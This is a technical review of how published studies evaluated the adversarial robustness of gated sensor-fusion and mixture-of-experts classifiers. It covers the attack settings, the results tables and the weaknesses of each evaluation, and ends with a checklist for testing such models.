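- The attacker's powers: which streams may change, whether one or several at once, the budget for each in its own units, and full knowledge of the gate.
- A description of the gate, including which streams feed it, whether it is hard or soft at inference, and every other route from a stream to the output.
- Clean accuracy, the oracle's accuracy for each attacked stream, and robust accuracy over a range of ε that extends to no limit.
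- The type of model and data behind each figure, with the number of test inputs and the uncertainty.
- Attack settings in full: loss, steps, step size, restarts, surrogate temperature, the number of random draws, and a plot showing that the loss had stopped rising.
- At least one attack that targets the gate's scores and the task together, run for each target branch where the settings are few enough.
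- An attack that does not use the model's gradients, and a transfer attack from a copy with a soft gate or none.
- Frozen-gate results, evaluated with the gate frozen and with the gate free, next to the joint attack.
- Results split by whether the gate still used the attacked stream, with the share of inputs on which the attack ended with a zero gradient.
- Robust accuracy computed from the worst result for each input across all attacks, not from the lowest average.
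- The saved adversarial inputs, in the sensor's own number format, and a separate script that checks the budget and runs the unmodified model on them.
- The checks that failed or that the testers skipped, with the reason.

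## What the published results on gated models establish

Published tests of gated models differ in the type of gate and in how directly they attack it. Yang and colleagues attacked a soft gate over real sensor streams, but without a separate loss for the gate. Bai and colleagues used such a loss to attack a soft gate that mixes two classifiers of the same image. Zhang, Xu and colleagues attacked a hard gate, also on single images. All three papers contain results that narrow their main claims, and some of the most useful of these results are in the supplements.

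### Odd-one-out fusion under a ten-step attack

Yang and colleagues started from fusion models trained on clean data. They froze the feature extractors, added the odd-one-out gate and its leave-one-out branches, and trained only the fusion part. At each training step, they attacked every stream in turn, with gradients taken through the whole gated model. They used the attacked inputs to train both the branches to predict correctly and the gate to identify the corrupted stream. In the driving model, they trained 6.8 million parameters and left 201.1 million unchanged.

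Because the extractors were frozen, training did not make the network that reads the colour image any harder to fool, so the defense depends entirely on the gate and the fusion layers.

The most relevant baseline is an older gate that multiplies each stream's features by a learned weight. Its designers built it to handle dropped or blurred inputs, and Yang and colleagues retrained it on adversarial ones. The table gives average precision for cars on KITTI, a driving dataset. The attack was ten-step PGD with a budget of 16/256, applied to one stream at a time.

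| Fusion method | Clean | Colour image attacked | LiDAR depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenated features, ordinary training | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Older gate, robust training | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out gate | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Oracle without the attacked stream | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

The gate is soft and the attack differentiated through the whole model, so the gradient included a gate term. The missing gradient that inflates results for hard gates therefore can't explain the 85.1. Of the three studies, only this one gives evidence that a gate can protect a model with real sensor streams, and its gate leads the older one by a large margin, 28 points.

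The comparisons with other defenses deserve some caution, because Yang and colleagues rebuilt those defenses themselves. Another robustly trained baseline, which passes the concatenated features through a linear layer, scored 4.0 with the colour image attacked, below the undefended model's 14.3. Its clean score also fell to 71.4, so it may have been badly tuned. The five-point gap between the odd-one-out gate and the oracle is more informative.

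KITTI is also an easy case for a gate, because it can drop any one of the three input streams and lose very little. On clean data, a detector using only the colour image scored 92.9 for cars, against 93.5 with all three streams. The LiDAR depth map alone scored 87.0 and the stereo depth map alone 88.3.

The streams in EPIC-Kitchens, a dataset of video clips filmed by people cooking, overlap much less. A prediction counts as correct only if the model gets both the verb and the noun right, out of 126 verbs and 331 nouns. The attack budget was 8/256 for video frames and motion, and 0.8 for the audio spectrogram.

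| Fusion method | Clean | Video attacked | Motion attacked | Audio attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenated features, ordinary training | 30.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Older gate, robust training | 30.6% | 6.2% | 14.3% | 7.0% |
| Odd-one-out gate | 31.4% | 16.8% | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| Oracle without the attacked stream | – | 21.9% | 23.8% | 25.6% |

When the video was attacked, the gated model reached 16.8%, while a model that used only the clean motion stream reached 19.0%. Under this attack, the gate therefore did worse than a fixed rule to ignore video and audio, although that rule would lose a lot of accuracy on clean inputs.

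The gate's error rate fits this pattern. The gate correctly identified the corrupted stream on 93.5% to 98.2% of attacked KITTI inputs, but on only 73.4% of kitchen clips with attacked video, where guessing would give 25%. It recognised clean kitchen clips as clean only 66.8% of the time. Yang and colleagues explain that the gate has less to compare when the streams share less information. Fusion is worthwhile because each stream adds something new, but this also makes a corrupted stream harder to spot.

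### The other attacks in the supplement

The supplement reports three more attacks on the kitchen model. A targeted attack pushes the prediction toward the verb and noun of a randomly chosen clip. A feature-level attack perturbs the output of one feature extractor by up to 3 units, instead of perturbing the sensor data. A transfer attack computes the perturbation on a classifier that uses only the attacked stream.

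| Attack on the odd-one-out model | Video | Motion | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the task loss, as above | 16.8% | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| Targeted | 17.5% | 24.5% | 27.7% |
| Feature-level | 20.8% | 22.7% | 23.5% |
| Transfer from a single-stream model | 24.5% | 25.6% | 27.1% |
| Oracle, for comparison | 21.9% | 23.8% | 25.6% |

None of these attacks did more damage than plain PGD. That is mildly reassuring, since a transfer attack that beat the white-box one would have been a clear sign of masked gradients. But the transfer attack left the model more accurate than the oracle on all three streams, so the model was still getting correct information from the stream under attack. We can learn little about the gate from an attack that weak. Yang and colleagues note that every robustly trained model did reasonably well against it, because it doesn't adapt to the defense.

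The feature-level and targeted results have another weakness. The linear-layer baseline has a clean accuracy of 30.5% in the main results but 23.9% in the feature-level table, and the clean accuracies of the other robustly trained models also change. The team probably retrained each model against the attack used to test it. If so, these tables don't show how one fixed gate performs under attacks it wasn't trained on.

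### How much of the robustness comes from the gate

Yang and colleagues also replaced the odd-one-out network with a random one. This made little difference on clean data, where average precision for cars was 90.1, against 90.6 with the trained gate, and kitchen accuracy was 30.1%, against 31.4%. Average precision for cars fell to 17.9 when the attack targeted the colour image and to below 2 when it targeted either depth map. Kitchen accuracy fell to 0.0% whichever stream was attacked.

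On these two tasks, almost all the robustness comes from the gate choosing well. The random-gate figures give only a rough idea of how much a successful attack on the gate could lower the model's performance, since the branches may have trained differently alongside a random gate. A joint attack on the gate and the task could matter a great deal here, because a good gate and a random one differ by about 67 points of average precision.

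The results differ on the third task, which uses CMU-MOSI, a set of filmed movie reviews. The model decides from video, audio and text whether each segment is positive or negative. The attack on the text stream replaced one word per sentence.

| Model | Clean | Audio attacked | Video attacked | Text attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenated features, ordinary training | 79.8% | 56.9% | 51.2% | 39.5% |
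| Random gate | 75.4% | 74.5% | 61.7% | 63.0% |
| Odd-one-out gate | 82.0% | 73.2% | 69.9% | 66.1% |
| All layers adversarially trained | 61.2% | 74.4% | 70.3% | 69.9% |

The random gate did slightly better than the trained one when the audio was attacked, and it accounted for most of the improvement when the text was attacked. Much of the gain on this task probably comes from training the fusion layers on attacked inputs, and a smaller part from the choice of branch. A tester who saw only the results for concatenation and the odd-one-out gate would credit the gate with the whole gain.

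The last row has a more serious problem, because the adversarially trained model scored higher under every attack than on clean data. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, since an attacker can always leave the input unchanged. Either the attacks turned some of the model's wrong answers into right ones, or the figures contain a reporting error. One known cause of the former is that an attack computed from the right answer can leave a trace of that answer in the perturbation, which the model learns to use during training. Either way, the row can't support the supplement's conclusion that odd-one-out fusion gives up only a little robustness compared with full adversarial training. The attacked figures in the other rows are also less certain if the same attack produced them.

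Part of the robustness of a gated model may come from fusing late. Yang and colleagues also tested ungated models on UCF-101 video clips, attacking one frame and leaving the others clean. A model that processed each frame separately and averaged the outputs kept 46.9% accuracy with two frames and 67.0% with five. A model that joined the frames at the input kept 16.3% and 22.5%. This is a best case for averaging, because the clean frames are close copies of the attacked one, and averaging failed completely on the kitchen streams. Still, the right baseline for a gate is an ungated model that fuses at the same stage.

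### Attacks the odd-one-out gate has yet to face

Ten steps of PGD from an unstated number of starts is a short attack. The strongest single model that Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained, an image classifier with a hard gate, kept 69.1% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 54.4% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy differs slightly between the two tests, so they may not have used the same trained model. Still, the odd-one-out model could easily have a similar gap of about 15 points between weaker and stronger attacks. The easiest way to check would be to run PGD with more steps and restarts and plot the loss.

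A gate loss is a more specific test. Suppose the attacker controls the camera. The odd-one-out gate can make three wrong choices, and they don't do equal damage:

- It can decide that all streams are clean, which gives most of the weight to the branch that fuses all three.
- It can blame the LiDAR depth map, which leaves the corrupted colour image and the stereo depth map.
- It can blame the stereo depth map, which leaves the corrupted colour image and the LiDAR depth map.

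If the gate mistakes a clean sensor for the corrupted one and drops it, the corrupted stream becomes one of two inputs instead of one of three. A thorough attack would therefore raise the score of each wrong choice in turn, then attack the task loss, for three runs per attacked stream. The reported detection rates can't replace this test, because Yang and colleagues measured them under an attack on the task loss alone.

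The KITTI gate also chooses separately at each position of the feature map, since its layers process one position at a time. To hide one car, an attacker only needs to change the gate's choice near that car. If the 93.5% detection rate is an average over positions, it could mostly reflect positions showing road and sky.

If an attacker corrupted two streams at once, even a perfect gate would have no safe choice, because each branch leaves out at most one stream. Yang and colleagues restrict their claims to digital attacks on one stream and list attacks on several streams as future work. Handling those attacks would require more branches. With three streams, adding a branch for each single stream would bring the total from four to seven.

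### A gate loss against a soft gate

Bai and colleagues carried out the most careful of these attacks on the gate itself. Their mixing network sets the weight α on a robust classifier, and an accurate but fragile classifier gets the remaining 1 − α. The attacker's obvious aim is to lower α, because PGD reduces the fragile classifier to nearly 0% accuracy. They tested four attacks of increasing strength:

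- A: PGD with 20 steps, with the gradient of the mixing network withheld.
- B: the same attack with the full gradient.
- C: AutoAttack with the full gradient.
- D: AutoAttack with an added loss that pushes α down.

They also trained three versions of the mixing network, on attacked images of types A, B and C. The table gives the results on CIFAR-100 at ε = 8/255.

| Mixing network trained on | Clean | A | B | C | D |
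|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83.99% | 40.04% | 30.59% | 23.54% | 23.78% |
| B | 83.96% | 39.80% | 34.48% | 26.37% | 26.17% |
| C | 80.90% | 39.26% | 38.92% | 32.94% | 32.80% |

Columns A and B differ only in whether the attack uses the gate's gradient. For the network trained on A, the results differ by 9.5 points, which is how much a test can overstate robustness by leaving the gate out of the backward pass. On CIFAR-10 the difference was only 0.6 points, so the size of the error depends heavily on the model.

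The explicit gate loss in D added at most 0.2 points to the effect of C. This is expected for a soft gate that isn't saturated, because the task loss already has a gradient through α. In the top row, accuracy was slightly higher under D than under C. That could not have happened if D had run the gate loss as an extra attack alongside the existing ones and counted the worst result for each image. D probably changed the loss inside the existing attacks, which would let the gate term use up some of the budget.

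Attack D also pushes α in only one direction. When Bai and colleagues aimed an attack almost entirely at the robust classifier, with α above 0.9967, the fragile classifier did better on the resulting images. An attacker who has fooled the robust classifier therefore wants α to stay high. AutoAttack can find such images through the task loss, but testing with a dedicated loss for each direction would take only one more run.

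The network trained on A kept 40.04% accuracy against A but only 23.54% against C, so a learned gate mainly resists the attacks it saw in training. The training in version C also included a randomly weighted term that pushed α down, so the resulting network resisted D after training on a similar kind of attack.

The best gated mixture was less robust than its robust classifier alone, with 32.94% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 36.98%. Its clean accuracy was higher, at 80.90% compared with 69.17%. Bai and colleagues present the method as a better trade between accuracy and robustness, and these results support that. In their headline result on CIFAR-100, which uses stronger classifiers, the mixture gained ten points of clean accuracy and lost about four points of robust accuracy. They tested those models with AutoAttack and reported that its gradient-free part lowered accuracy by less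 than 0.2 points, which they cite as evidence against masked gradients.

Bai and colleagues return the logarithm of the mixed probabilities, an implementation choice worth copying. Most attack code expects raw class scores and applies its own softmax. If the mixture returned probabilities, the attack would apply softmax a second time, which can flatten the gradient and make the model look robust.

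### Limiting what a fooled gate can do

Bai and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds even when the attacker controls the fragile classifier completely. Let m be the robust classifier's lead under attack, meaning the probability it gives the right class minus the highest probability it gives any other class. At worst, the fragile classifier puts all its probability on one wrong class, which contributes −1. The mixture's lead is then at least

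αm − (1 − α)

and the answer can't change as long as m is at least (1 − α)/α. With α = 0.8, the robust classifier needs a lead of 0.25. With α = 0.5 it needs a lead of 1, which is the largest possible. In one of their CIFAR-10 experiments, the robust classifier's median lead on attacked images it got right was 0.933, enough for any α above about 0.52. This explains why, with α fixed in advance, the mixture's accuracy under attack rose from near zero to over 30% as α passed 0.5.

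The guarantee does not cover the mixing network unless α has a lower limit. Bai and colleagues note that a designer can impose one, so that even an attacker with full control of the gate cannot push α below it.

The same arithmetic applies to a sensor model in which a camera branch and a LiDAR branch each output class probabilities and neither uses the other's data. If the gate can never give the camera a weight above w, and the LiDAR branch's top class leads by m, a corrupted camera can't change the answer when m is at least w/(1 − w). For w = 0.4, the required lead is 0.67. Because the attacker can't alter the LiDAR data, the tester can measure m in a single clean run. But with the camera's weight capped, the model can't rely mainly on the camera when the LiDAR detects nothing. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs on which the LiDAR branch is unsure, and it fails for models that fuse features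 before the final prediction, because features have no fixed upper bound.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues prove a bound for gated models in general, but it doesn't cover the hard gate they test. Their proof splits the change in the output into a gate part and a branch part:

F(x+δ) − F(x) = Σᵢ [wᵢ(x+δ) − wᵢ(x)] eᵢ(x+δ) + Σᵢ wᵢ(x) [eᵢ(x+δ) − eᵢ(x)]

It then assumes that every weight and every branch output has a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast it can change as the input changes. The guaranteed radius is the model's lead divided by a sum of these constants. A top-1 weight jumps from 0 to 1 at the gate's boundary, so it has no such constant, and the radius shrinks to zero. The printed bound for a single model is also about twice as large as it should be, because it allows for an attacker lowering the right class's score by the full allowed amount but not for the attacker also raising the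 rival's score.

### Hard gates and attacks on one part

Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the branches are weaker than the gate. They base this on accuracy, which stayed above 50% when they attacked only the gate but fell below 4% on CIFAR-10 and below 30% on TinyImageNet when they attacked only the branches. These figures are for the complete model, so the 50% doesn't mean that the gate made the right choice half the time.

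The gate-only attack is also a poor test of the gate. It holds the branch outputs at their clean values, so under top-1 selection it can only choose among four fixed answers. If all four branches are right on the clean image, changing the selection can't increase the error, however easy the gate is to steer. The attack can also stall because top-1 selection has zero gradient. Counting how often the gate changed its choice would have tested the gate directly.

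Zhang, Xu and colleagues knew that top-1 selection can defeat gradient attacks, and their appendix includes a *smooth attack*. They compute the perturbation on a copy of the model that replaces the selection with a weighted average of all four branches, then test it on the real model.

| CIFAR-10 model | Clean | PGD on the whole model | Smooth attack | PGD on the branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.14% | 52.54% | 46.02% | 3.11% |
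| Adversarial training | 79.08% | 53.74% | 51.03% | 73.85% |
| Their own method | 77.81% | 69.09% | 68.96% | 75.71% |

Smoothing the gate lowered the first robust accuracy figure by 6.5 points, while holding the weights fixed lowered it by 49. The smoothed attack uses the smooth gate in both the forward and backward passes, so BPDA, which keeps the hard gate in the forward pass, would have been a better test. Testing a hard-gated model with only one "adaptive" attack of this kind can still overstate its robust accuracy by more than 40 points.

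The method in the last row trains the model on attacked images and adds a penalty when the branch with the second-highest gate weight changes its output under attack. The penalty is meant to make a switch to that branch harmless. The method addresses a problem seen in ordinary adversarial training, where clean accuracy fell by more than 20 points between epochs 80 and 90. The paper attributes the drop to the gate sending attacked images to a branch that had received little robust training. The new method raised the whole-model figure by 15 points over adversarial training. Under AutoAttack it scored 54.4%, against 44.2% and 38.9% for two other published defenses. These results are good evidence that hardening the branches helps, at least when every branch sees the same image.

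A second model from the same study can also be more vulnerable to an attack on one part than to an attack on the whole. This model mixes a standard gated classifier with a robust one, which has a fixed weight of 0.7. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Combined model | Whole model attacked | Robust half attacked | Standard half attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, halves trained separately | 33.64% | 34.20% | 14.34% |
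| CIFAR-10, halves trained jointly | 54.55% | 51.13% | 45.55% |
| TinyImageNet, halves trained separately | 51.27% | 56.25% | 26.88% |
| TinyImageNet, halves trained jointly | 52.91% | 60.98% | 28.82% |

In every row, the attack on the standard half lowered the combined model's accuracy the most. True robust accuracy is at most the lowest figure in the row, so the jointly trained TinyImageNet model has a robust accuracy of at most 28.82%, although Zhang, Xu and colleagues emphasise the 52.91%. They use the lowest of their figures to measure the robustness of single gated models, and the same rule would also be appropriate here.

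Bai and colleagues found the reverse in a similar mixture. When the robust classifier had a fixed weight above 0.55, attacking the mixture did more damage than attacking either classifier alone. Hard gates may explain the difference, since both halves of the other model contain them and Bai and colleagues' classifiers do not, but the two studies also differ in architecture and attack code.

### Whether the gate or the branches are the weak point

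The finding from single-image models that branches are the weak point is misleading for sensor fusion. In a single-image model, every branch sees the same attacked image, so the gate can do little to protect the model. In sensor fusion, at least one branch usually has clean data. A good gate can then protect the model even when its other branches are completely fragile, as the odd-one-out model's gate does on KITTI, while a bad gate can lose that advantage.

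Earlier results on image models are consistent with this. In V-MoE, attacks changed many routing decisions with little loss of accuracy, and in *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, most of the wrong answers under attack occurred with the routing unchanged. A stable gate is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer. Robustness depends on whether the attacker can reach a gate setting in which the selected branches fail. The gate in a fusion model has to withstand attack on every input if the branches are fragile, but it can sometimes be wrong without harm if they are robust.

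It makes sense to run the forced-setting and frozen-gate checks first, because they show how fragile the branches are when they receive the attacked stream. If the branches fail almost everywhere, as Yang and colleagues' results with frozen extractors suggest they would, most of the effort should go into attacking the gate.

### The combination these studies leave open

| | Yang and colleagues | Bai and colleagues | Zhang, Xu and colleagues |
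|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Three separate streams | One image | One image |
| Gate | Soft | Soft | Hard |
| Attack gradient passes through the gate | Yes | Yes, in B, C and D | In the smooth attack |
| Loss aimed at the gate | None | Yes, in one direction | Yes, but with the branch outputs held fixed |
| Gate and task attacked together | Through the task loss only | Yes | Through the task loss only |

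None of the three papers attacks a hard gate over separate sensor streams using a loss that covers both the gate and the task. The joint attack on video mixture-of-experts models has a closer objective, but in those models a single video stream feeds the router and every branch.

Someone who deploys an odd-one-out model might keep only the most probable branch at inference to save computation, unintentionally making the gate hard. Clean accuracy would probably change little, since the gate is usually right on KITTI. But the ten-step attack of Yang and colleagues would stall on every input where the gate excluded the attacked stream, so the measured score could rise above 85.1 even though the model was no harder to fool.
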